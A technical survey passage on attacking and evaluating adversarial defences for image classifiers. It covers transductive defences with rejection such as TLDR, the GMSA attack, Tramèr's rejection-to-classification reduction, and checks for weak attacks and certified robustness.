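In step 2 the attacker can maximise either the average loss over the networks or the lowest loss. In the example, once the attacker has both A and B, "up" has the highest average (2, against 1.5 for the others) and the highest minimum (2, against 0). The two methods can give different results, though. If the 3s in the table were 5s, "left" and "right" would each average 2.5, and an attacker maximising the average would return to them. Cross-entropy has no upper limit, so one badly fooled network can dominate the average. Maximising the lowest loss avoids this but is harder, because each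 step follows the gradient of only the network with the lowest loss. Chen, Wu and colleagues used more PGD steps for this method as the collection of networks grew.

GMSA was tested on four transductive defences that never reject inputs. RMC fine-tunes the network on the training examples nearest to each test input. DENT adjusts only the normalisation layers, to make the network's predictions more confident. DANN trains the network to use features that look alike in training and test inputs. TADV repeats adversarial training from scratch, with new random numbers, whenever a batch arrives. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a budget of $8/255$. The transferred attacks use a fixed network as the stand-in. The DENT row uses the most robust of seven base networks.

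| Defence | Fixed network, AutoAttack | Transferred AutoAttack | Transferred PGD | Fixed-point attack | GMSA, average | GMSA, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMC | 44.3% | 77.9% | 71.7% | 40.8% | 42.5% | 39.6% |
| DENT | 58.0% | 64.4% | 59.5% | 59.3% | 59.6% | 59.6% |
| DANN | 0% | 66.6% | 60.5% | 54.0% | 5.5% | 8.6% |
| TADV | 45.3% | 72.1% | 59.1% | 58.6% | 54.1% | 57.8% |

Under the fixed-point attack, RMC made its base network slightly worse and DENT improved its own by little more than a point, although both looked much better under transferred AutoAttack. Attacking the whole collection made a large difference only for DANN, where it lowered accuracy by a further 48 points. Which version of GMSA is stronger varies. Against DANN on MNIST, the average version left 79.4% accuracy and the worst-case version left 6.2%.

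TADV is the exception, with a gain of about nine points over a fixed network. Each network it produces is an ordinary adversarially trained one, so an attacker who had the final weights could presumably bring it down to about 45%. TADV does better because the attacker has to choose the attacked inputs before those weights exist. A defender who reused the network on later inputs would lose that protection once the weights leaked.

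### A defence that retrains and rejects

Palumbo and colleagues call their defence TLDR, for Transductive Learning Defense with Rejection. It first trains a base classifier $h$ on $n$ labelled examples $(x_i, y_i)$ and $m$ submitted inputs $z_j$ by minimising

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \Big[L(x_i,y_i) + \max_{x' \in B_\varepsilon(x_i)} L(x',y_i)\Big] + \frac{\beta}{m}\sum_j \max_{z' \in B_\varepsilon(z_j)} L\big(z', h(z_j)\big).$$

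The first sum is adversarial training on clean and attacked versions of each training image. The second trains the network to keep its label constant around each submitted input. TLDR then applies the neighbourhood rule to $h$, with rejection radius $\varepsilon/4$.

The second sum uses the network's own label $h(z_j)$ because the defender doesn't know the true one. If that label is wrong, training pushes the decision boundary away from the input and makes the rule more likely to accept the mistake. Palumbo and colleagues reduce this risk by leaving out the second sum for the first half of training and giving it a small weight ($\beta = 0.176$) afterwards. GMSA treats every trained network as a constant, so it doesn't deliberately exploit this weakness, and an attacker who could steer the training might do better.

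The design comes from a theorem for two classes. Suppose an attacker moves a clean input $x$ a distance $\varepsilon$ to $z$, and let $q$ be the point a third of the way along. If $h$ gives the correct label everywhere within $\varepsilon/3$ of $q$, a rejection rule with radius $\varepsilon/3$ can't accept a wrong label at $z$. The points $q$ and $z$ are $2\varepsilon/3$ apart, so the balls of radius $\varepsilon/3$ around them touch. The label is correct where they touch, so if $h$ mislabels $z$, the rule finds the disagreement and rejects $z$.

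The defender therefore needs robustness only near $q$, which is closer to the clean data than $z$ is. The theorem requires a classifier in the chosen family that is perfectly robust up to $2\varepsilon/3$, whereas the corresponding result without rejection requires $2\varepsilon$. But the defender sees only $z$ and has to allow for every possible $q$, so the procedure in the proof may find no suitable classifier unless the stronger $2\varepsilon$ condition also holds. The argument doesn't cover the experiments directly, because with a radius of $\varepsilon/4$ the balls no longer touch.

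### The rejection-aware attack

Retraining changes what counts as an error. On a fixed network, the evaluator tests the clean input and all its perturbed versions. Here the defence sees only one version of each input, the one the attacker submits. For a selective classifier $f$, submitted inputs $z_j$ and clean inputs $x_j$, the error is

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}\big\{(z_j = x_j \text{ and } f(z_j) \neq y_j)\ \text{ or }\ (z_j \neq x_j \text{ and } f(z_j) \notin \{y_j,\bot\})\big\}.$$

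Rejection counts as an error only when the input is unaltered. For each image, the attacker must therefore choose whether to alter it and try to get it accepted with a wrong label, or leave it alone and hope the defence mislabels or rejects it.

The attack by Palumbo and colleagues adds both possibilities to GMSA. In each of ten rounds, it does the following:

1. Train the defence on the current test set, starting with the clean one, and measure the error.
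2. For each image, maximise the average or the minimum over all networks so far of the cross-entropy plus the rejection-avoidance term, with that term's weight set to zero while the label is correct.
3. Count the share of past networks that accept the altered image with a wrong label, and the share that mislabel or reject the clean image.
4. If the clean image has the higher share, submit it unaltered.

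The attack is meant to return the set with the highest error. (The printed algorithm never updates its record of that error, so taken literally it would return the last set tested.)

The example on a line shows why several networks help the attacker. The clean input is at −0.5, the attacker can reach 0.5 and the rejection radius is 0.3. Suppose three training runs put the decision boundary at −0.1, 0 and 0.15. At 0.35, the first two networks accept the wrong label, but the third rejects the input because its boundary is only 0.2 away. At 0.5, all three accept the wrong label. An attacker who had only the first network could have stopped at 0.25, where the other two would reject the input.

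For the choice in step 4, suppose that six of eight networks reject a clean photograph and five of the eight accept its altered version with a wrong label. The attacker submits the clean photograph because more networks get it wrong. This choice is a guess, because the defence retrains its network after the attacker submits the photograph.

### How well TLDR held up

The table gives TLDR's accuracy under each attack, with a small network for each dataset (ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10). PGD and AutoAttack target a stand-in network that the attacker trained. The figures are the same in the 2023 preprint and the 2024 version.

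| Attack on TLDR | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| GMSA, cross-entropy only | 98.8% | 85.3% |
| Transferred PGD, cross-entropy only | 99.1% | 79.4% |
| Transferred PGD, with avoidance term | 98.8% | 78.1% |
| Transferred AutoAttack | 98.9% | 75.6% |
| GMSA, with avoidance term | 97.2% | 73.9% |

On CIFAR-10, GMSA without the avoidance term was the weakest attack, even though it attacked up to ten networks. Adding the term improved it by 11.4 points and made it the strongest. An evaluator who adapted the attack to the retraining but not to the rejection would have done worse than one who transferred images from a single network.

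The AutoAttack result is more worrying for the evaluation. AutoAttack isn't designed for rejection or retraining, yet it came within 1.7 points of GMSA, which is designed for both. On a fixed network with rejection, an attack using the same avoidance term beat AutoAttack by 13.4 points. Either transfer to an unseen network removes most of the term's advantage, or GMSA is still considerably weaker than the best possible attack.

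The 2024 version adds a much larger network, WideResNet-28-10. With it, TLDR reaches 81.6% on CIFAR-10 while rejecting 11.1% of inputs, and 57.9% on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, while rejecting 17.1%. Palumbo and colleagues compare these scores with 71.1% and 42.7% for the best fixed networks that always answer. The comparison favours TLDR because a fixed network gets no credit for declining to answer and faces attacks on its actual weights. They compared different attacks only on the small networks.

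An ablation shows where the robustness comes from. The table gives the lower of the two GMSA results for each combination.

| Defence | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh training only | 93.5% | 51.6% |
| Plus training on test inputs | 90.0% | 51.6% |
| Fresh training with rejection | 97.5% | 72.5% |
| Rejection and training on test inputs (TLDR) | 96.7% | 73.9% |

(The MNIST figure for TLDR is lower than the 97.2% in the previous table, although both should come from the strongest attack. The rejection rates differ too, at 58.8% here and 12.6% in the main results.)

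Training on the test inputs, which makes the defence transductive, adds 1.4 points on CIFAR-10 with rejection and nothing without it. On MNIST, it makes results worse. Rejection adds more than 20 points on CIFAR-10.

The defence in the third row repeats adversarial training with rejection for each batch, using new random numbers each time. The two conflicting figures for a fixed network of this kind, attacked directly, were 45.8% and 63.4%. If the networks are comparable, between 9 and 27 of the 72.5 points depend on the attacker not having the final weights.

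Rejection contributed less on CIFAR-10 under a Euclidean attack budget of $128/255$. TLDR reached 84.5% while rejecting 0.7% of inputs, and TADV, which can't reject, reached 81.3%.

### When the retrained part is a discriminator

An older transductive defence with rejection is far easier to attack, because its rejection rule has an ordinary gradient. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) lets the attacker replace the test inputs with any others, with no perturbation budget. Its algorithm, Rejectron, trains a classifier $h$, then searches for another that agrees with $h$ on the training data but disagrees with it on many test inputs. It rejects every input on which the two disagree, and repeats the search until the remaining disagreement is small. An unsupervised version, URejectron, compares pairs of classifiers.

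Rejectron comes with a proof. With $n$ training and $n$ test examples, and for a family of classifiers with VC dimension $d$ (a measure of how flexible the family is), the share of accepted mistakes and the share of wrongly rejected clean inputs both stay, with probability at least $1-\delta$, below

$$\sqrt{\frac{2d}{n}\log 2n + \frac{1}{n}\log\frac{1}{\delta}}.$$

With 50,000 examples and a VC dimension of 1,000, this bound is already above two-thirds. Deep networks have far higher VC dimensions, so the proof gives no useful guarantee for them.

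In tests on German traffic signs, Chen, Wu and colleagues found that URejectron handled transferred PGD images but let through nearly invisible changes made with Carlini and Wagner's attack. It also rejected every image they had brightened slightly. In an earlier version of that work, *Towards Adversarial Robustness via Transductive Learning*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2021) acknowledge that rejecting harmless changes doesn't violate URejectron's guarantee, which limits rejections only for unaltered inputs.

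The implementation that Palumbo and colleagues attacked replaces the search over classifiers with a discriminator, a second network $d$ that learns to tell training inputs from test inputs. The defence rejects an input when the discriminator is confident enough that it comes from the test set. The attacker maximises

$$L(x', y) + \lambda\, L_d(x', \text{test}),$$

where $L_d$ is the discriminator's cross-entropy for the label "test". Raising it makes the input look like training data, which the defence accepts. Both terms have ordinary gradients, so each attack step needs two backward passes and no inner search. The attack still runs inside GMSA because the defender retrains the discriminator on every batch.

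Palumbo and colleagues report Rejectron's results at its best-performing confidence threshold. On MNIST, it kept 72.1% accuracy and rejected 27.4% of inputs. On CIFAR-10, it kept 14.5% accuracy, with a threshold so high that it rejected nothing. Lower thresholds on CIFAR-10 gave almost 100% rejection and almost zero accuracy. A rejection counts as an error only when the input is unaltered, so the attacker must have submitted nearly all of those images clean. The defence fails when its discriminator can recognise clean test images as test images, because it then rejects them too.

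### What the attack costs

As on a fixed network, a run of 100 steps against TLDR on CIFAR-10 needs about 1,100 gradients per image for each network attacked. The first round attacks one network and the tenth attacks ten, which makes

$$(1 + 2 + \dots + 10) \times 1{,}100 = 60{,}500$$

gradients per image. The printed algorithm never tests the set from the last round, so an evaluator following it could stop one round early and save 11,000 of them.

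That total is for the average version. If the number of steps in the worst-case version grows in proportion to the number of networks, as it did for Chen, Wu and colleagues, the total rises to $(1^2 + 2^2 + \dots + 10^2) \times 1{,}100 = 423{,}500$. Palumbo and colleagues don't say whether they scaled the steps this way.

The attacker also has to train the defence ten times. With the published settings, one training run requires roughly 26 million gradient computations, including those for its PGD steps. Ten runs require about 260 million, and the average version's search over all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images requires another 605 million. Altogether, the attack needs nearly 900 times as much computation as 100 steps of ordinary PGD on a fixed network.

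The average version still searches less per image than CHCMOA does against a single network. The training runs are more inconvenient, because each has to finish before the next round can start.

### What the cost means for attackers and evaluators

Palumbo and colleagues note that attacking TLDR takes substantial resources, but the defender also has to do a full training run for every batch. They recommend the defence only where users can wait for a batch about as large as the training set. On the estimates above, the average version takes an attacker about 33 times as much computation as the defender uses on the same batch, which a well-funded attacker could afford.

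Most attackers wouldn't need the full attack. Training one stand-in network and running PGD with the avoidance term takes about 4% as much compute and leaves TLDR at 78.1%, compared with 73.9% under the full attack. That four-point difference matters little to an attacker who needs only a few images to succeed.

Real attackers face other obstacles that the experiments leave out. GMSA chooses every input in the batch, but someone attacking a public service would control only a few and have to guess the rest. This may not matter much for TLDR, since the ablation suggests that the test inputs have little influence on the network. The attacker would also need the training data or a good substitute.

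The computation required mainly limits how thorough evaluators can be. Palumbo and colleagues don't mention varying GMSA's starting point, step size or target class, which CHCMOA varies, and each variation would multiply the size of the search. They also give no margins of error for the main results, although a difference of one or two points between attacks could come from randomness in training.

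A transductive defence trains on the whole submitted set, so images that succeeded in different sets might fail when submitted together. An evaluator therefore can't combine attacks by counting an image as broken whenever any of them breaks it. The evaluator has to put the best attacked version of each image into a new set, retrain the defence on it and measure the error again. This takes one extra training run and could combine the successes of AutoAttack and GMSA, whose results on CIFAR-10 are so close that they may well be breaking different images.

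## Telling a robust defence from a failed attack

An evaluator can confirm a successful attack by running the defence on the altered image. If the defence accepts the image and gives it a wrong label, the attack worked, however crude the gradient used to find the image. A failed attack is harder to interpret, because either no such image exists within the budget or the attack searched badly. The second is a serious possibility when the gradient is approximate. The straight-through estimator and the frozen maximiser both give the right slope in some places and the wrong one in others, and the attacker can't tell from the loss which slopes to trust.

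RMC, the defence that fine-tunes its network on the training examples nearest to each test input, shows how large the resulting error can be. In *Towards Adversarial Robustness via Transductive Learning*, Chen and colleagues attacked a version built on a CIFAR-10 network with standard training. Its accuracy was 97.6% under the PGD attack its developers had used, but only 8.0% to 8.5% under three attacks that took the fine-tuning into account. Even without those three attacks, the 97.6% was suspicious, because RMC's accuracy on clean images was 93.1%. An attacker can leave every image unaltered, so accuracy under the best possible attack can't exceed clean accuracy.

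### Rejection at ε is as hard as classification at ε/2

Most inflated results are harder to spot than that. Tramèr found a more general way to judge a claim without running an attack. He proved that a selective classifier robust at budget $\varepsilon$ yields an ordinary classifier robust at $\varepsilon/2$, and vice versa.

To go from rejection to classification, take a selective classifier $f$ that labels the clean input $x$ correctly and never accepts a wrong label within $\varepsilon$ of it. Build a classifier $g$ that always answers. Given an input $\hat{x}$, it returns $f$'s label if $f$ accepts. If $f$ rejects, $g$ searches within $\varepsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ for any input that $f$ does accept and returns the label of that one. (If there is none, it guesses.)

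Suppose an attacker has moved $x$ by at most $\varepsilon/2$ to reach $\hat{x}$. The search always has something to find, because $x$ itself is within $\varepsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ and $f$ accepts it. Any accepted point $x'$ in the search region satisfies

$$\|x'-x\| \le \|x'-\hat{x}\| + \|\hat{x}-x\| \le \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2} + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2} = \varepsilon,$$

so $f$ gives it the correct label, and $g$ answers correctly. Tramèr compares this to error-correcting codes, where a code that can detect a given number of errors can correct half as many.

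In the one-dimensional example, the boundary is at 0, the rejection radius is 0.3 and the clean input is at −0.5. The defence accepts the label +1 only above 0.3, so it is robust at a budget of 0.8. With half that budget, 0.4, an attacker can reach −0.1, where the defence rejects. The classifier $g$ then searches from −0.5 to 0.3, and every accepted input in that range has the correct label, −1.

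For the other direction, start with a base classifier $h$ that is robust at $\varepsilon/2$ and apply the neighbourhood rule with radius $r = \varepsilon/2$. The rule accepts the clean input, because no label changes within $\varepsilon/2$ of it. If the rule also accepted a wrong label at some $\hat{x}$ within $\varepsilon$, then $h$ would give that wrong label everywhere within $\varepsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$. The midpoint between $x$ and $\hat{x}$ lies in that region, but it is also within $\varepsilon/2$ of $x$, where $h$ is always right. So no such $\hat{x}$ exists. (Tramèr states the theorem for any metric, but this step needs a midpoint. Every norm supplies one.)

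This version of the rule rejects every clean image within $\varepsilon/2$ of the boundary, so its clean accuracy is only as high as the robust accuracy of $h$. A smaller radius rejects fewer clean images but weakens the guarantee. In *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection*, Chen and colleagues prove a more general bound. It implies that for a radius $r$ of at most $\varepsilon/2$, the error with rejection at $\varepsilon$ is no higher than the error of $h$ at $\varepsilon - r$. With their CIFAR-10 settings, consistent prediction-based rejection (CPR) should therefore do at least as well at $8/255$ as its base classifier does at about $6.6/255$. If an attack pushed CPR below that level, the most likely explanation would be that the defence's own PGD search was missing label changes.

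Neither construction is practical, because each needs an exact search through a region around the input, which takes too long for a deep network.

### Using the reduction to check a claim

The reduction is still useful for comparing results. Suppose a new defence is reported to have 90% robust accuracy with rejection on CIFAR-10 at $8/255$. If the figure is correct, there is also a classifier with 90% robust accuracy at $4/255$, built from the same network and training data. When Tramèr wrote, the best known classifier trained without extra data reached about 79% at that budget. A 90% result would then have meant either a breakthrough in ordinary robust classification or that the attack used to evaluate the defence was too weak.

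Tramèr thinks it unlikely that the implied classifier, which is extremely slow, is better because it does more computation. Adversarial training already reaches 100% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10's training images, which suggests that the shortfall on test images comes from too little data. Larger networks do help, though. In the 2024 paper by Palumbo and colleagues, the larger version of one design scores 71.1% at $8/255$ and the smaller scores 65.1%. But a larger network also uses more computation in training, whereas Tramèr's construction adds a search to an already trained network.

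He applied the check to 14 published detectors. Many of their developers reported only error rates, so he calculated an upper bound on the robust error by adding three of them: the classifier's ordinary error, the share of clean images the detector rejects and the share of attacks it misses. For one CIFAR-10 detector, these rates were 5%, 20% and 19% for changes of up to 4.0 in Euclidean distance, which implies a robust accuracy of at least 56%. The best classifier he knew of scored 10% at half that distance. The sum can count the same image more than once, so the claimed robustness may have been even higher.

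The table gives a selection of the results, including some on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

| Dataset | Norm | Budget ε | Claimed accuracy with rejection at ε | Best classifier at ε/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | $\ell_\infty$ | 0.5 | 98% | 94% |
| MNIST | Euclidean | 4.2 | 99% | 72% |
| MNIST | Euclidean | 8.9 | 74% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Euclidean | 2.7 | 43% | 36% |
| CIFAR-10 | Euclidean | 2.9 | 75% | 30% |
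| CIFAR-10 | $\ell_\infty$ | 8/255 | 66% | 79% |
| CIFAR-10 | $\ell_\infty$ | 20/255 | 81% | 59% |
| ImageNet | $\ell_\infty$ | 2/255 | 30% | 55% |
| ImageNet | $\ell_\infty$ | 10/255 | 76% | 30% |
| ImageNet | $\ell_\infty$ | 26/255 | 7% | 5% |

Twelve of the 14 detectors claimed higher robust accuracy than the best classifier achieves at half the budget. Tramèr calls the implied classifiers far beyond the state of the art, which is fair for most of them but overstates a lead of two points, as in the last row. Most of the developers had tested only fixed attacks that ignored the detector. The 74% claim on MNIST came from a test with an adaptive attack, but the budget of 8.9 is larger than the average distance from a digit to the nearest image of a different digit, so an attacker could have swapped one for the other.

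For current claims, the ceiling comes from RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers. Palumbo and colleagues compared TLDR's scores with the 2024 records, which were 71.1% on CIFAR-10 and 42.7% on CIFAR-100 at $8/255$. A claim of higher scores with rejection at $16/255$ would therefore need a very good explanation. The CIFAR-10 record had been 66.6% a year earlier, so the 79% ceiling for $4/255$ is probably out of date too.

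### What the check can't settle

A claim below the ceiling may still be wrong. Roth and colleagues (2019) claimed 66% at $8/255$ for their detector, which is listed in the table. It passes the check easily, but Tramèr and colleagues circumvented it and twelve other defences in 2020. The check also needs a measure of distance that obeys the triangle inequality, which rules out attacks that paste a patch onto an image. It also cannot use results that developers report only as a single detection score averaged over all thresholds.

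A closer comparison reveals more failed attacks. Palumbo and colleagues trained networks of the same design for a budget of $4/255$, then attacked them without rejection at $4/255$ and with rejection at $8/255$.

| Network | Dataset | No rejection, 4/255 | With rejection, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | 56.4% | 56.4% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | CIFAR-10 | 60.2% | 60.1% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | CIFAR-100 | 30.7% | 30.7% |

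They conclude that their PGD-based rule achieves in practice what Tramèr's slow construction achieves in theory. The match is very close, but the theorems don't imply it. If these runs used the paper's usual rejection radius of $2/255$, an exact search would guarantee only the network's accuracy at $6/255$, which is presumably lower than its accuracy at $4/255$. The measured accuracy above that guarantee could be real robustness, or the attack could have failed to find adversarial inputs that exist.

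The first row also helps in choosing between the two conflicting figures for adversarial training with rejection, 63.4% and 45.8%. Both are well below 79%, so the general check doesn't rule out either. But 63.4% would imply that a classifier made from a ResNet-20 does seven points better than a ResNet-20 trained directly for $4/255$. Although this is possible, the implied gap is another reason to prefer the lower figure.

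The check isn't justified for transductive defences. In their 2023 preprint, Palumbo and colleagues describe 79% as the theoretical upper bound on robust accuracy and treat TLDR's lower figure of 73.9% as a point in its favour. They don't derive the 79%, but it matches the best accuracy at $4/255$ in Tramèr's paper. That makes it the best result so far, which a better classifier can exceed. In the 2024 version, TLDR reaches 81.6% with a larger network, and the main text no longer mentions the upper bound.

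Exceeding 79% doesn't count against TLDR either. Tramèr's proof requires the selective classifier to accept the clean image $x$ when the attacker submits $\hat{x}$. A transductive defence trains on $\hat{x}$ and labels only $\hat{x}$, so its network might reject or mislabel $x$ without this counting as an error. The search in the proof could then return a wrong label or nothing.

The opposite direction also fails, as Palumbo and colleagues explain. Training a transductive classifier to be robust at $\varepsilon/2$ and then adding the neighbourhood rule does not guarantee robustness at $\varepsilon$, because the known guarantee for transductive learning covers only the points that the defender trains on, while Tramèr's argument needs a guarantee for every point within $\varepsilon/2$ of the clean image. Training for robustness of $\varepsilon/2$ around the submitted input instead would require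 a classifier that is perfectly robust at $2\varepsilon$, and then rejection gains nothing. Palumbo and colleagues therefore divide the budget into thirds in their own theorem.

Some evidence suggests a similar factor of two for transductive defences. Palumbo and colleagues report that, on MNIST, TLDR at a budget of 0.6 kept 96.2% of the accuracy that transduction without rejection had at 0.3. But both accuracies were measured with attacks that may be too weak.

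### Testing the attack

An evaluator can also test the attack itself, and one of the simplest ways is to raise the budget until the attack has to succeed. On a pixel scale from 0 to 1, an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 1 lets the attacker turn any image into any other. If the defence labels a clean cat and a clean dog correctly, the attacker can replace either with the other, so neither counts as robust. Only one class can contribute to robust accuracy, so robust accuracy can be at most about 10% on a test set with ten equal classes. If it is still 40% at this budget, the attack has failed to find adversarial images that certainly exist.

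The network must stay the same while the budget rises. Palumbo and colleagues trained a new MNIST network for each budget, and the accuracy of the classifier without rejection improved at budgets beyond 0.6. They explain that networks trained for very large budgets give nearly equal probabilities to all classes, which makes adversarial examples slightly harder to find. On a fixed network, CPR's robust accuracy with rejection fell as expected, from 57.1% to 21.9% with the better of its two base classifiers, when the CIFAR-10 budget doubled to $16/255$.

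Running an attack for more steps can show that the search had not finished, and restarting it from other points can show that the result depended on where it began. On the line, the attack with a frozen maximiser and a constant weight of 1 moves away from the boundary, from the clean input at −0.5 to −1.5, and more steps will not change that. From any start to the right of about −0.27, however, the cross-entropy is steep enough to move the attack across the boundary. A random start within the budget has a 39% chance of being in that region, so at least one of five random starts would succeed 91% of the time. With thousands of pixels, the odds may be much worse.

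Trying several losses guards against relying on one that rewards the wrong inputs, but agreement between weak attacks is little evidence of robustness. In their work on transductive defences, Chen and colleagues tested a variant of RMC on MNIST. Its accuracy was 89.6% under a PGD attack and 80.7% under the fixed-point attack, so the attacks might have seemed to be converging. The two versions of the Greedy Model Space Attack (GMSA) then reduced accuracy to 27.1% and 3.4%.

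If combining several attacks on a fixed network gains little over the best single attack, either few breakable images remain or the attacks share a weakness. For CPR, Chen and colleagues found that the full set of attacks lowered accuracy by at most 0.9 points more than CHCMOA, the strongest single attack, and no further than CHCMOA on MNIST. A shared weakness is plausible here because the two strongest attacks, CHCMOA and HCMOA, both work by raising confidence in a wrong label.

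The rejection rate under attack shows how an attack is failing. When Palumbo and colleagues attacked adversarial training with rejection on MNIST, the defence rejected 85.2% of the inputs and had a robust accuracy of 96.8%. Most of these attacks had therefore ended too close to a decision boundary, and a better rejection-avoidance term might have made some of them succeed. If the defence had instead accepted the images with their correct labels, the evaluator would need an attack that was better at crossing the boundary. The two versions of GMSA failed in quite different ways against an MNIST defence that retrains from scratch and rejects. They left almost the same accuracy, 97.5% and 98.0%, but the defence rejected 64.6% of inputs under one version and 20.2% under the other.

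Another test is to try images made against a different network. If they fool the defence more often than a direct attack does, the direct attack is following a poor gradient. If they don't, the direct attack may still be weak, since the transferred images may fail only because the two networks differ.

The binarization test, which Zimmermann and colleagues introduced in 2022, measures the attack more directly. The evaluator modifies the classifier so that every test image has an adversarial version within the budget, then counts how often the attack finds one. A low rate shows that the attack is inadequate, whatever it achieved on the real defence. A high rate is weaker evidence that the attack is adequate, since the planted examples may be easier to find than natural ones. Palumbo and colleagues used this test to check how well their loss handles rejection.

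Choosing among losses, gradients and search methods still takes an expert. Tramèr and colleagues designed their 2020 attacks by hand, one defence at a time. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (Yao et al., 2021) automated part of this work by searching over combinations of these components. For ten of the 24 defences tested, the search found clearly stronger attacks than AutoAttack. But an automated search can only combine the components it is given, so someone would probably have to add a term for avoiding rejection before it could attack a neighbourhood rule well.

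### Attacks that use only the defence's answers

A decision-based attack avoids the gradient problem by using only the defence's output, which is a label or a rejection. To attack a photograph of a cat, it starts from an image that the defence accepts and labels as something other than a cat, such as a clean photograph of a dog. It then moves towards the cat photograph in small random steps, keeping each step only if the defence still accepts the image and does not label it a cat. The attack succeeds if it gets within $\varepsilon$ of the cat photograph.

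On the line, suppose an attack on the clean input at −0.5 starts from another clean input at 2, which has the label +1. The attack can move towards −0.5 by repeatedly halving the distance until it reaches the edge of the accepted region at 0.3, which is 0.8 from −0.5 and within the budget of 1. It never enters the rejected band, so it avoids the conflict that pushes a gradient attack back towards −0.5.

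Images are harder because most random directions in 3,072 dimensions are nearly useless. Practical versions take longer steps when many succeed and shorter ones when most fail, and they may estimate the direction of the boundary from a batch of answers. Each query to CPR on CIFAR-10 takes ten gradients, all computed in the defence's own search, so 10,000 queries take about 100,000 gradients. CHCMOA uses four times as many per image, and the frozen-maximiser attack uses about 90 times fewer.

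A decision-based attack makes far less use of each computation than a gradient attack, so it should normally do worse. If it does better, the gradient was misleading, but the evaluator learns little about the defence from the expected result. Decision-based attacks are also impractical against TLDR, which requires another training run for every new answer.

Some gradient-free attacks also use the class scores. Tramèr measured his $\ell_\infty$ baseline on MNIST with one of these, the Square attack, which changes square patches of the image at random and keeps the changes that raise the loss. A selective classifier may withhold its scores when it rejects, and the attacker would then have no scores to guide the search inside the rejected band.

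### Proving robustness without an attack

A certified defence comes with a calculation that proves no allowed perturbation of a given image causes an error. Its certified accuracy is a lower bound on the true robust accuracy, whereas accuracy measured under an attack is an upper bound. A weak certificate makes a defence look worse than it is, so it can't lead an evaluator to overrate the defence as a weak attack can.

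Sheikholeslami and colleagues (2021) certify networks with an abstain class $a$. They have to show that, for every wrong class $i$ and every $x'$ in $B_\varepsilon(x)$,

$$\max\big(z_y(x'),\, z_a(x')\big) > z_i(x').$$

This means that Laidlaw and Feizi's combined loss is negative for every input the attacker is allowed to use. A common way to prove this is to give each pixel an interval instead of a single value and calculate, layer by layer, the interval each output must lie in.

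The two-coordinate example from earlier shows why such proofs often fall short. An input is mislabelled when $m = 0.55 - u$ is negative and accepted when $g = u - 0.5v - 0.2$ is negative. With a budget of 0.6, $m$ can fall to −0.05 and $g$ to −1.1, so separate intervals can't exclude an attack. But $m$ and $g$ can't both be negative at the same point, because

$$m + g = 0.35 - 0.5v \ge 0.05.$$

Adding the two before taking the interval cancels $u$ and proves the defence is safe. In a deep network, computing intervals separately loses such relationships at every layer, and tighter methods need much more computation.

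The certified accuracies on CIFAR-10 are low. Tramèr compares the results of Sheikholeslami and colleagues with those of the best certified classifier without rejection at half the perturbation budget.

| Budget ε | Certified accuracy with rejection at ε | Certified accuracy without rejection at ε/2 |
|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 37% | 39% |
| 16/255 | 32% | 33% |

The columns agree to within two points, as expected from the factor of two. Tramèr cautions that the reduction is less informative for certified accuracy. With unlimited computing time, anyone could certify a robust network by checking every point, so a slow classifier with high certified accuracy would not be surprising.

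A certified classifier can serve as a selective one by trying to certify each input at $\varepsilon/2$ and rejecting it if the proof fails. By the midpoint argument, the classifier in the right-hand column would have a certified accuracy of 39% at $8/255$, slightly above the purpose-built detector. But it would label only 39% of clean images correctly and reject or mislabel the rest. An abstain class avoids this problem because the network can accept a clean image even when it has to reject some altered versions. Baharlouei and colleagues (2022) extend the approach to several abstain classes.

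At $8/255$, the 37% certificate is well below the 57.1% that CPR kept under attack, though the true figure for CPR could be much lower. At $16/255$, the order reverses, with the certificate guaranteeing 32% while Chen and colleagues had already reduced CPR to 21.9%. They had trained CPR only for $8/255$, which probably explains much of that difference. They also trained their own version of the abstain-class defence, and their attacks reduced it to 9.5% at $16/255$. This doesn't contradict the certificate, because a certificate applies only to the network it was computed for, and another network trained by the same method needs its own.
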